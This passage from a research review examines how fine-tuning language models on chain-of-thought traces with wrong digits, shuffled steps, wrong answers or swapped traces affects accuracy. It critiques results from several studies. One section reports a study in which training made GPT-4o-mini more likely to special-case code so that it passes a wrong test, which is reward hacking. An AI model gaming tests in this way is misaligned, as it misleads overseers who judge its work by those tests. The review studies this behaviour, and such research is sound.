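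In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give an example in which additional wrong steps do more harm without any error spreading. They trained small transformers from scratch to combine two facts. The data used abstract symbols, but the task was like being given a person, "mother" and "birthplace", and writing the mother and then her birthplace. Replacing only the second result with a random one had little effect when fewer than 20% of the traces were noisy, but replacing both results did far more damage with noise in just 5% or 10% of the traces.

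Both replacements were random, so the first error did not carry forward into the second. The two conditions differ in the position of the errors as well as their number, since only the second condition puts errors in the first step. The model also saw each individual fact without errors elsewhere in its training data, which may have made it less sensitive to noise in the second step.

### Noise in a handful of examples

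Havrilla and Iyer also put noisy traces in few-shot prompts, which give a model a few worked examples without changing its parameters. They used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. With six clean examples, the model scored 92% on addition, 37% on medians of five numbers and 27% on multiplication.

GPT-4 was much more sensitive to static noise than the fine-tuned model. On addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell in proportion to the share of noisy examples and reached zero. On medians it fell to 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing one of the five numbers. Dynamic noise destroyed performance on both tasks even when few of the examples contained it. Six examples offer little opportunity to average out random digits, so these results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning is robust because it averages out noise. This is only indirect evidence, because the two experiments used very different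 models.

Some earlier studies found that wrong examples in a prompt hardly mattered. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that those studies used familiar tasks, so the model did not need to learn the method from the examples. Later results are mixed even for ordinary reasoning prompts. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* reports that irrelevant thoughts in the examples lowered a model's accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%.

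### Long traces with damaged content or order

Unlike column addition, long natural-language traces contain false starts, checks and changes of direction. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared several ways of damaging such traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered copies of 4,618 traces in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had answered maths problems correctly.

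The model averaged 66.3% on four sets of competition and school maths problems when trained on the original traces, and 63.1% when trained on the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy for the other conditions, with the share of digits, sentences or steps affected in brackets.

| Change to the training traces | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest levels |
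|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5 (20%) | 64.2 (50%) | 62.0 (70%), 2.7 (100%) |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 (100%) |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 (100%) |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 (100%) |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 (100%) |

Li and colleagues list an average of 56.7 for the model before fine-tuning, but the four scores they give for it average 54.2. After training on fully shuffled steps, the model's average was slightly below the first figure and about two points above the second, so whether that training helped depends on which figure is correct.

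The random digits are local errors, because Li and colleagues changed them after the trace was complete. They drew each replacement from 0 to 9, so a digit could keep its value. The correct digit therefore remains the most likely one until every digit is replaced, which puts the theoretical threshold at 100%. When 70% of digits are replaced, the correct digit still has probability 0.37, against 0.07 for each of the others. The collapse to 2.7% at 100% fits the theory, though they ran no tests between 70% and 100% to show where it began. The collapse also shows that fine-tuning on these traces can overwrite the model's existing arithmetic ability.

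Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. The smaller differences in the table give little support to that conclusion. AIME 2024, one of the four tests, has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the overall average by 0.8 points. Training on wrong-answer traces lowered the average by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points. Removing 20% of the sentences with reflective words apparently lowered scores by 4 points, while removing 50% barely changed them, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

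The contrast also depends on the amount of damage. Shuffling, deleting or replacing a third of the steps left accuracy between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits. Structural damage clearly lowered accuracy more than wrong digits did only when it affected 67% of the steps. As with static and dynamic noise, the percentages measure different things, and there is no obvious way to equate a wrong digit with a misplaced step.

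### What broken order teaches

Li and colleagues divided the traces into steps by having another model mark each backtrack, self-check and change of direction. They altered only the thinking part of each trace, not the written solution after it, so even the fully shuffled examples ended in a correct explanation of the answer.

After training on fully shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although nothing came before it. Models trained on replaced steps wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". SFT would be expected to produce this. The first step in a shuffled trace usually comes from later in the original, so the model learns to begin in the middle. It also learns to write steps whose premises are missing from the context. Each statement may be true, but the model no longer has examples of one step establishing the premises for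 the next.

The order of the lines matters much less when a model only has to read the answer off a finished trace. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reordering the lines of such a trace hardly affected accuracy. The model already has all the intermediate results in its context, whereas a model writing a trace has to produce them before it can use them.

Deleting steps also shortens the traces. After training on traces with all the thinking removed, the model wrote about 620 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 13,000 after training on intact traces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter responses could have reduced accuracy. When they trained the same model on ordinary short solutions, its average fell to 43.8%. The 49.5% for complete deletion could therefore come from training on short solutions rather than from broken logic. At 67% deletion, responses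 were still about nine times as long as the untrained model's, but accuracy was no better.

Li and colleagues suggest that the deleted steps were valuable because they showed how to handle mistakes and dead ends. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested a more selective deletion. It first removed repeated approaches from long traces, then also removed mistaken ones, keeping the path to the right answer. The second removal slightly lowered the trained model's performance. Failed attempts therefore seem to help the model somewhat, but losing them does not explain a drop of 17 points.

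### Two kinds of wider damage

Both studies found that models tolerate a great deal of local damage and that wider damage harms learning more, but they tested different kinds of wider damage. Havrilla and Iyer used dynamic noise, which fills the trace with false values but keeps the steps in order and mostly consistent with one another. Li and colleagues shuffled the steps, which breaks the links between them without changing the values. The shuffling results therefore do not confirm that propagated errors are harmful, and the dynamic noise results do not show that order matters.

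Li and colleagues' wrong-answer traces come closest to propagated errors, since in most of them some mistake must have carried through to the final answer. Training on them lowered performance by 3.2 points, whereas strong dynamic noise made performance collapse completely. The amount of error probably explains much of this difference. A trace can reach a wrong answer through one mistake in thousands of tokens, but dynamic noise can introduce an error at every new number.

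*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a trace. The problem is to compute a long product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. The trace starts and ends the product one term too late, cancels correctly, and gets 503/2. This early error propagates and makes the answer wrong, but the trace still demonstrates the right method, and most of its steps are sound.

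Yu and colleagues repeated the wrong-answer comparison on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained four other models on each set separately. On average, models trained on wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right-answer traces.

These percentages look high partly because they include accuracy the models had before training. With the standard SFT loss, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 29.2% when trained on right-answer traces and to 26.7% when trained on wrong-answer traces, so the wrong-answer traces produced 79% of the improvement that the right-answer traces did. By the same measure, Li and colleagues' model kept about 73% of the improvement with wrong answers and 64% with 70% random digits. The flawed traces still helped,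 but less than the comparison of total accuracy suggests.

Neither wrong-answer experiment controls how the errors are arranged. Yu and colleagues note that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, with late arithmetic slips or small indexing mistakes, and they limit their conclusion mainly to such flaws. Sorting traces by answer also tends to put harder problems in the wrong-answer set, because a model fails them more often.

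### The role of existing skills

Before Li and colleagues trained it, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH500, one of the four tests, so it did not need the traces to learn how to multiply. On a familiar calculation it would already give the right digit a high probability, and a few thousand traces with scattered random digits may not have been enough to change that. It lacked the habit of working through a problem at length, which traces with corrupted digits still demonstrate.

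Two further results support this explanation. Li and colleagues got about the same improvement when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, which other researchers have found less effective for teaching new knowledge. Yu and colleagues trained two models, each only on problems it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts (444 problems for the smaller model and 643 for the larger). With repeated traces for each problem, the gains came close to those from 3,000 random problems. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require answers to problems the models couldn't already solve reliably.

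Pythia-410m had much less prior knowledge. It had to learn the procedure from the noisy traces, so the addition result is better evidence that a model can learn a skill from examples with most of their digits wrong. But addition is the simplest task in that study, and tolerance for errors fell when the written steps showed less of the calculation. Li and colleagues' results do not show that a model could learn unfamiliar mathematics from traces with 70% random digits, because their model was probably relying on mathematics it already knew. Training from scratch on shuffled or swapped traces removes that advantage.

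### Steps behind the scores

Both studies evaluated the trained models mainly by their final answers. Havrilla and Iyer examined some of the failures, and Li and colleagues counted tokens and reflective words, but neither study measured how often a trained model's steps were wrong. A model trained on random digits could therefore be writing correct steps, or writing wrong ones and silently correcting them. Which it does might also depend on how it generates text, since a model that had learned the digit frequencies in Li and colleagues' 70% condition would write a wrong digit 63% of the time if it sampled.

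The studies did not test recovery or faithfulness either. According to the theory, a model trained on static noise should rely less on its written steps and return to the question, while one trained on dynamic noise should continue from whatever number it has written. High accuracy after static noise is consistent with the first prediction but does not establish it, because a model that rarely writes a wrong number can be accurate whether it relies on its written steps or returns to the question.

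Havrilla and Iyer's program could be used to test directly whether models carry an error forward, because it can compute both the true next number and the number that would follow from a planted error. A researcher could give the same partial trace, with one wrong value, to models trained on static noise (local errors) and dynamic noise (errors that spread), and record which of the two numbers each model writes next. The two training sets would need equal numbers of wrong values and traces of similar length, to separate the effect of errors spreading from the effect of their quantity.

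## Experiments on the position and type of the error

The noise in Havrilla and Iyer's traces could fall anywhere, so their experiments don't show whether an early mistake affects a model differently from a late one. Misra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions in which a program had inserted a mistake in either the first equation or the last. They also varied the type of mistake, the share of traces that contained one, and whether the stated answer was right.

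### Planting the model's own kinds of mistake

Misra and colleagues wanted realistic errors, so they first studied how the model fails. They taught it the trace format with 50 minimal examples, trained it with GRPO for 5,000 steps, and collected 601 test traces that ended in wrong answers. They defined six types of error based on 30 of these traces, and two of the researchers then classified all 601 by hand. The six types cover 93.51% of the wrong traces.

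A program then inserts an error of one type in a correct solution, recalculates the later equations from the wrong value, and rewrites the answer to match. It could do this for 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions. The others skip or imply steps, so the program could not trace a number from one equation to the next.

In one of the problems, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The task is to find the size of the class.

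| Version | First equation | Last equation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 | 18 |
| Calculation error | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong operand | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
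| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

The first three errors in the table are in the first equation and the other three are in the last, but the program can insert every type in either place. Misra and colleagues drew the calculation errors from a distribution fitted to the model's own mistakes, so the two match in size. The inserted errors look less realistic in form, since a model that gets 6 × 2 wrong would probably write another whole number rather than 10.41722.

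Each error came in three versions. In the first, both the trace and the answer are wrong, as in the table. In the second, the trace is wrong but the answer is right, which makes it a flawed positive. In the third, the trace is right but the answer is wrong. Six error types, two positions, three versions and ten corruption levels (from 10% to 100% of the traces) give 360 configurations, and training on clean solutions brings the total to 361.

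### Wrong traces and wrong answers

For their main results, Misra and colleagues counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right, a measure called pass@2. The model scored 43.61% after fine-tuning on clean solutions. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted traces rose, averaging 13.80% at full corruption. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 21.99% of the problems in a single attempt, and a second attempt cannot lower the score, so fine-tuning on fully corrupted traces made the model worse on average. The worst configuration scored 0.04%.

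This loss is far larger than the 3.2 points Li and colleagues measured after training on wrong-answer traces, but their model was about thirty times larger and their traces were much longer. A GSM8K solution has only a few equations, and Misra and colleagues put the error in the same place every time, which gives the model a regular pattern to learn.

Training on right traces with wrong answers lowered test scores the most, followed by wrong traces with wrong answers, then wrong traces with right answers. This order is weak evidence about which traces teach better reasoning, because the test scores only the stated answer. When the trace and answer are both wrong, the answer still matches the last computed value, so the model learns to copy that value and will be right whenever its own trace is right. When a wrong answer follows a right trace, the model learns to state something other than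 the value it has just computed. It could then correctly compute 18, write another number and score zero. A test that scored the steps might rank this model first.

### Why the first equation matters more

Corrupting the first equation lowered accuracy more than corrupting the last. Misra and colleagues plot this gap without stating its size.

It isn't obvious that accuracy should differ between the two conditions. Suppose a share r of the examples have both a wrong trace and a wrong answer, and the model reproduces the planted error at that rate. In a chain where each equation uses the one before, an unrepaired error makes the final answer wrong wherever it occurs. The model would therefore lose the same share of its right answers in both conditions.

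The gap may partly come from the amount of wrong text. GSM8K solutions contain each result twice, once inside a calculator annotation and once after it, and they repeat the inputs in the same way. In the two-equation example, a calculation error in the first equation produces seven wrong numbers, counting the answer, while an error in the last equation produces three. For a chain of n equations the counts are 4n − 1 and 3, so at four equations the early error produces five times as many wrong numbers. Many of these are also long decimals. After 10.41722, the model has to learn from multiplications that a model of this size can hardly carry out.

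Another possible explanation is that the gap comes largely from the flawed positives. If only the last equation is wrong, the earlier values are still correct, and the model can reach the right answer by redoing one calculation. If the first equation is wrong, every value that depends on it is wrong too, and the model has to redo the whole chain without writing it down. The gap would then reflect how hard the error is to repair rather than how its position affects what the model learns.

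The averages also include the configurations in which the trace is right and only the answer is wrong. Because no equation in these traces contains an error, the "position" can affect only which wrong answer the program supplies. A third of the data behind the comparison therefore does not test position. Separate curves for the three versions would show where the gap arises, but Misra and colleagues report only the combined ones.

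The result supports the conclusion that an early error that propagates is worse training data than a late one, but it does not show that the early position is harmful in itself.

### A matched test of position

Placing local errors at both ends of a trace would separate the effect of an error's position from that of its extent. Some GSM8K problems also allow a matched test with errors that propagate. In one, the solution calculates the total lengths of a baker's rolls, croissants and baguettes, then adds the three. These lengths don't depend on one another, so a wrong length for the rolls affects the same later values as a wrong length for the baguettes, namely the sum and whatever follows from it.

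The order of those calculations is also arbitrary, so the same wrong line could come first in one training set and third in another. The two sets would contain the same errors and answers and differ only in where the errors appear, so position would be the cause of any difference in accuracy.

Such a test would also need more than two positions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) recommends corrupting each position in turn when testing how finished models use their steps, because the closing answer line can dominate the result. Training experiments face a similar risk, since the last equation comes right before the scored answer. It would also help to separate flawed positives from traces with wrong answers, and to check the trained models' steps as well as their answers.

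Other training studies give little evidence on position. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, 20% of the training traces contain one to four corrected errors at random places. More complex ways of choosing the places did not improve error correction, but the models barely learned to correct their own errors under any scheme. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), the planted error is always in the first step, so there is no later position to compare.

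### What reinforcement learning restored

After fine-tuning, Misra and colleagues trained each of the 361 models with GRPO for 40,000 steps, sampling eight attempts per step and rewarding correct answers. The model fine-tuned on clean solutions reached 60.71% accuracy. The average at every corruption level was within half a point of that score, and the worst configuration was 1.83 points below it. With 1,319 test problems, chance alone can produce differences of that size. Neither the type nor the position of the original errors visibly affected final accuracy.

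This recovery came from correct feedback, not from the corrupted data. GRPO used the GSM8K training questions with their true answers, the same kind of problem that the model had learned from false solutions. The worst model's recovery is more surprising, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Its pass@2 score of 0.04% means that about one attempt in 5,000 was right. If the rate was similar on the training questions, roughly 60 of the 40,000 steps would have included a right answer even without improvement. Each success makes the next one more likely, so a few early successes may be enough to start the recovery.

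Accuracy after fine-tuning was also uncorrelated with accuracy after GRPO, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.00 depending on how many attempts the measure allowed. The final scores hardly varied, so there was little variation for the starting accuracy to explain. The lack of correlation therefore reflects the same finding as the recovery.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the GSM8K solutions with minimal "form-only" examples. Each has a question such as "What is 655 + 115?", a one-line trace and an answer. The sum is right in the correct version and a random number in the incorrect one, for example 655 + 115 = 26.

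| Training before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Clean GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct form-only examples | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect form-only examples | 69.30% |
| Best correct form-only set | 69.82% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a trace, while reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. The low score without any fine-tuning fits this view, because that model's traces were badly formatted and the test accepts an answer only if it follows an exact marker. The same model solved 80.1% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each, so much of what it lacked was consistency, in format or in reasoning.

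The comparison between eight false examples and thousands of correct solutions does not isolate the effect of correctness, because the two sets also differ in length, subject and quantity. With four passes through the data in batches of four, the model gets eight updates from the eight examples and almost 7,000 from the full set. Misra and colleagues suggest that the longer training and the detailed solutions both limit what the model later explores. They did not test eight full GSM8K solutions, which would have separated these two effects.

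There is also no reason to think false sums are better than true ones. The incorrect set led by 8.4 points at eight examples but had no consistent advantage at larger sizes. Misra and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and such a large gap between two similar sets suggests that single runs vary a good deal. The general advantage of form-only training is more secure, since eleven of the twelve form-only sets led to higher accuracy than any of the 361 GSM8K configurations.

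These results cover only final answers, from one small model on one set of school problems. Misra and colleagues did not measure whether the model's steps were valid after GRPO, which rewards a correct answer reached through flawed steps as much as one reached through sound steps.

### Earlier work on false explanations

Retraining does not always fully restore a model. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on about 20,000 questions about science, common sense, reasoning and programming. Most were multiple-choice, and for these ChatGPT had written one explanation of the right answer and one of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Cho replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the true explanations with false ones.

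| Share of false explanations | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1, average of all tests | 54.71% | 52.75% | 52.06% | 50.06% | 47.96% |
| LLaMA 2, average of all tests | 57.00% | 55.80% | 54.11% | 51.08% | 45.70% |
| LLaMA 1, MMLU | 53.00% | 49.97% | 48.06% | 39.39% | 26.45% |
| LLaMA 2, MMLU | 57.49% | 54.41% | 52.73% | 49.28% | 19.74% |

LLaMA 2, the stronger model, lost 11.30 points on average, compared with 6.75 for LLaMA 1. Cho concludes that better models are more sensitive to false data, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, LLaMA 2 scored clearly below the 25% expected from guessing. Scoring below chance requires using information about the right option to avoid it, so LLaMA 2 may have lost more because it learned the false pattern better.

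The point at which the score collapsed fits the theory of random errors. If a question has four options and the false explanations are spread evenly across the three wrong ones, the right option remains the most common until 75% of the explanations are false. LLaMA 2 still scored 49.28% on MMLU at that level, and its score collapsed only when all the explanations were false. The errors are then no longer random in one respect, because no example gives the right answer.

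Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the true explanations. It recovered most of its performance on most tests but did not match a model that had seen only true explanations. The corrupted models in Misra and colleagues' experiment did catch up, but their second phase of training was long, and they were tested only on the kind of problem they had practised. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that reinforcement learning repairs this damage better than fine-tuning.

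### Random slips and repeated rules

Invented numbers reduced accuracy most slowly of Misra and colleagues' six error types. The program draws them evenly from 1 to 1,000. Even when 90% of the traces contain one, the right number is still by far the most likely, with a probability of about 10% compared with less than 0.1% for each invented number.

Wrong operators are systematic errors because the program always swaps addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, so an equation with one operator has only one possible mistake. Forgotten steps follow a similar rule, turning "14 + 2 = 16" into "14 = 14". Both types should therefore do more harm than random errors once more than half of the traces contain them.

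Calculation errors are random, yet they also did more damage than invented numbers, possibly because they are small. Under the distribution that Misra and colleagues fitted, about two thirds of the errors would change a 12 to a value between 11 and 13. Most of the wrong values therefore begin with "11." or "12.", and the model may learn to add decimals to whole numbers and so get the answer wrong.

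In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random and systematic errors more cleanly. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in one training set and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. The two sets differed only in how regular the errors were.

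To measure what a model had learned, Krestnikov divided the probability it gave to the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the generator could produce. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the training errors were random and 48.8% when they followed the false rule. Much of the 1.2-point shortfall with the false rule disappears when the right and wrong solutions have the same length. So the models gave random errors slightly less probability than their training frequency, but did not do the same for errors that followed the false rule.

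The difference was larger when the models solved new problems by always choosing the most probable token. The model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of them, compared with 35.5% for the model trained on the false rule. Part of this gap arises because random errors split their probability among many wrong solutions.

Frequency also affected the two kinds of error differently. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with its 20% share of the training data. Both results fit the thresholds that theory predicts.

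Repeated errors varied in their effect. One of Krestnikov's false rules changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct. With this rule, the correct solution received 55.6% of the probability. He has no tested explanation for this exception. A rule that changes a single step may be easier to discount than one that shapes the whole solution, but the experiment was not designed to compare error positions.

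The advantage of correct solutions over random errors was also inconsistent in smaller models. Models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions on Krestnikov's main measure with this data, partly because small models assign probability to solutions that never occurred in training. In a larger version of the experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the scores again stayed above 50% for random errors and close to 50% for a single false rule.

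### A repeated flaw with right answers

Developers could remove Krestnikov's false solutions, and most of Cho's, by checking the answer, but this check would miss a flaw that recurs in traces with right answers. Few experiments isolate this case. Misra and colleagues' grid contains 120 configurations with wrong traces and right answers, including some in which every trace has a swapped operator. Models trained on these configurations lost the least accuracy, but nobody has reported whether the models swap operators on new problems.

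The closest experiment with a measured change in behaviour concerns reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task properly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) used short programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails the wrong test, so a model can pass it only by writing code that treats its input as a special case.

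They had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It did so 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only those with honest code, and checked the results with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model wrote special cases more often than the original model. When the training prompts kept the instruction, the same examples made the model write special cases less often. The honest code was identical in both conditions, so the effect depended on how the response related to the prompt.

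The content of the traces probably explains this result. Half of them mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identify a test as wrong. In one trace, the plan is to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy a false test, but the code that follows correctly returns the largest. This resembles a silently repaired error. When trained without the instruction, the model learns to produce such plans unprompted. On a new problem, it may then follow such a plan, since models usually write code that agrees with their stated reasoning.

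Azarbal and colleagues considered another explanation, called subliminal learning. In the standard demonstration, described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a copy of the same model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. If the honest code carried a similar hidden signal, the effect should largely disappear in a different model. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 on the same 146 examples. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o and fell in the other two, which had started at high rates. In all three models it was higher than after training with the instruction left in, so the effect is not purely subliminal.

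The fall in special-casing in the GPT-4.1 models shows that training on honest results has some effect. Examples of honest code can reduce special-casing in a model that already reasons about passing the tests, but they can introduce the idea to a model that seldom does. In GPT-4o-mini, this second effect outweighed the effect of the honest code.

The experiment differs from training on arithmetic traces that repeat a false step, because the flaw appears in only some of the traces and is often an intention rather than an invalid deduction. The examples are also few and come from one narrow task, although Azarbal and colleagues saw the effect in a multiple-choice version too. They have not trained a model on the code without the traces. Several readers proposed this comparison, and they agreed it would be valuable. If special-casing still increased without the traces, the reasoning text could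 not be the only cause.

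## Training on traces that are invalid throughout

In most of the experiments described so far, the flawed traces still addressed the right problem. Researchers have also trained models on traces from a different problem, or with part of the text shuffled. The stated answers stay correct, so these experiments test how much of a trace's benefit depends on its content.

### Problems that a program can check

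Measuring validity means checking thousands of traces step by step. A program can't do this reliably for ordinary traces, because their language is ambiguous and a problem can have many correct solutions. Puzzles and synthetic word problems avoid both difficulties. A program generates each problem and records every quantity and permitted step. The training traces follow a fixed format, which the model learns to copy and a checker can read.

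*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the iGSM problems to study how small models learn to reason. A generator picks items from a hierarchy, such as habitats, animals and organs, and randomly sets which quantities depend on which others. It describes each dependency in one sentence, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about one quantity. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

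In one very short problem, Newt Nook has 13 gila monsters and 4 more skinks than gila monsters, and the question is how many animals it has. A valid trace would be:

> Define Newt Nook's Gila Monster as a; so a = 13. Define Newt Nook's Skink as b; so b = 4 + a = 4 + 13 = 17. Define Newt Nook's Animal as c; so c = a + b = 13 + 17 = 7.

This trace has three operations, since setting a value, copying a value and combining two values each count as one operation. The problem doesn't define the total number of animals, so the model has to infer that it is the sum of the counts for the two species.

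The checker would reject "4 + 13 = 16" as bad arithmetic. It would also reject a step that used the wrong quantity, even if its value happened to be right, because it compares inputs by name, not value.

Ye and colleagues trained models on iGSM problems with up to 15 operations and found that they could often solve problems with more than 20. The models also rarely calculated anything the question did not require, which the team took as evidence of planning. The same team later used iGSM to study retry data (training solutions that contain mistakes followed immediately by corrections), and Puduppully and colleagues used it to study invalid traces.

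### Traces from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, each on about 51 million freshly generated problems with up to 15 operations. The models differed only in the trace between the question and the answer. One model had correct traces, one had none, and one had traces from other problems. For the rest, the experimenters shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace.

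The table shows the percentage of correct answers at different levels of difficulty. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
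| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| First 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 81.7% of problems in the training range. However, the model trained without traces solved 87.6%, so the swapped traces did not help and probably did some harm. On harder problems, both models scored close to the 15% they would get by always answering 0. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.

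The averages in the first column are high partly because nearly half of those problems have four operations or fewer. Both models solved almost all of these, so a model of this size can evidently carry out several operations without writing them down. At ten operations, the model without traces solved 58.2% of problems, while the model with swapped traces solved 36.6%.

For the Newt Nook problem, the model trained on swapped traces wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, set every quantity to 0, and then correctly answered 7. It wrote almost the same trace for a problem about the bones of sharks and bass. The SFT loss leads to such similar traces because a swapped trace has nothing to do with its question. The question doesn't help predict the trace, so the most probable trace is about the same for every question, and it contains almost no information that could help with the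 answer.

It is less clear why models trained on swapped traces did worse than models trained without traces. The traces make up most of the text the model has to predict, so learning them may have taken capacity away from learning the answers.

### How an unreadable passage can help

None of the models trained on shuffled traces wrote a valid trace either, but some were much more accurate. With 10% of sentences shuffled, accuracy matched that of clean training. The 2-point lead at 23 operations isn't meaningful, since two clean runs of the same recipe differed by ten points there. With 30% shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for the model trained without traces.

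A shuffled trace fails the check because of its first passage, but the later sentences are intact. The 10% condition scrambles 21% of the tokens because it shuffles whole sentences, and the other 79% form ordinary, readable steps. The check is all-or-nothing, so these traces get the same score as traces about canned peas.

The intact part of the trace leaves the model fewer operations to do without readable steps. If each sentence is roughly one operation, shuffling 30% of a 15-operation trace hides the first four or five. The model trained without traces solves problems of that length at least 98% of the time. Shuffling half the trace hides seven or eight operations, and that model's accuracy falls to 94% on problems with seven and 85% on those with eight. This can't account for the whole drop to 42.9%, but the later steps may need several of the hidden values, and one mistake among them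 is enough to make the answer wrong.

The shuffled passage may also store useful numbers. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' examples, the solution requires the number of supermarkets on Wall Street, which is 22 + 14 − 23 = 13. The model writes 22, 14 and 13 among stray words and letters, and its first readable sentence then uses 13 correctly. In another example, the passage contains both 5 and 19, and the first readable sentence uses 5 instead of 19, which makes the answer wrong. This mistake would be expected if the model looked up values in the passage, because nothing there connects them to their names. But the model could also have recalculated the values from the question, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

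When the shuffling covers 75% or more of the trace, the models mostly fail to finish their output on harder problems. They therefore score below the 15% they would get by always answering 0, and their scores are a poor measure of how much they could calculate.

### Needlessly long traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, even those the question didn't need. This tests Ye and colleagues' claim about planning, because Ye and colleagues trained their models only on traces without unnecessary steps.

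The clearest evidence in these experiments that models learn habits from their training traces is how often they took unnecessary steps. On 15-operation problems, 99.9% of the traces had no unnecessary steps after standard training, compared with 40.2% after training on the long traces. The 40.2% overstates how well the model trained on long traces avoided unnecessary steps, because 37.8% of the problems contained nothing unnecessary to calculate. On average, that model calculated 2.45 of the 2.66 quantities it could have left out.

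The habit was weaker when some training examples lacked it. When 90% of the training traces were long and 10% were short, 73.9% of the model's traces had no unnecessary steps, far more than the 10% share of short traces in training. This may be because the steps in the long traces were in random order, which spreads the probability over many unnecessary next steps, just as random digits spread it over many wrong values. A model that always picks the most probable token may therefore skip the unnecessary steps.

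Training on the longer traces also raised accuracy on 23-operation problems to 68.7%, compared with 58.0% after standard training, and a second run gave 67.0%. On 15-operation problems, accuracy was lower, at 86.5% compared with 98.8%. Calculating everything gives the model practice in writing longer traces, which may help on problems longer than any it has seen.

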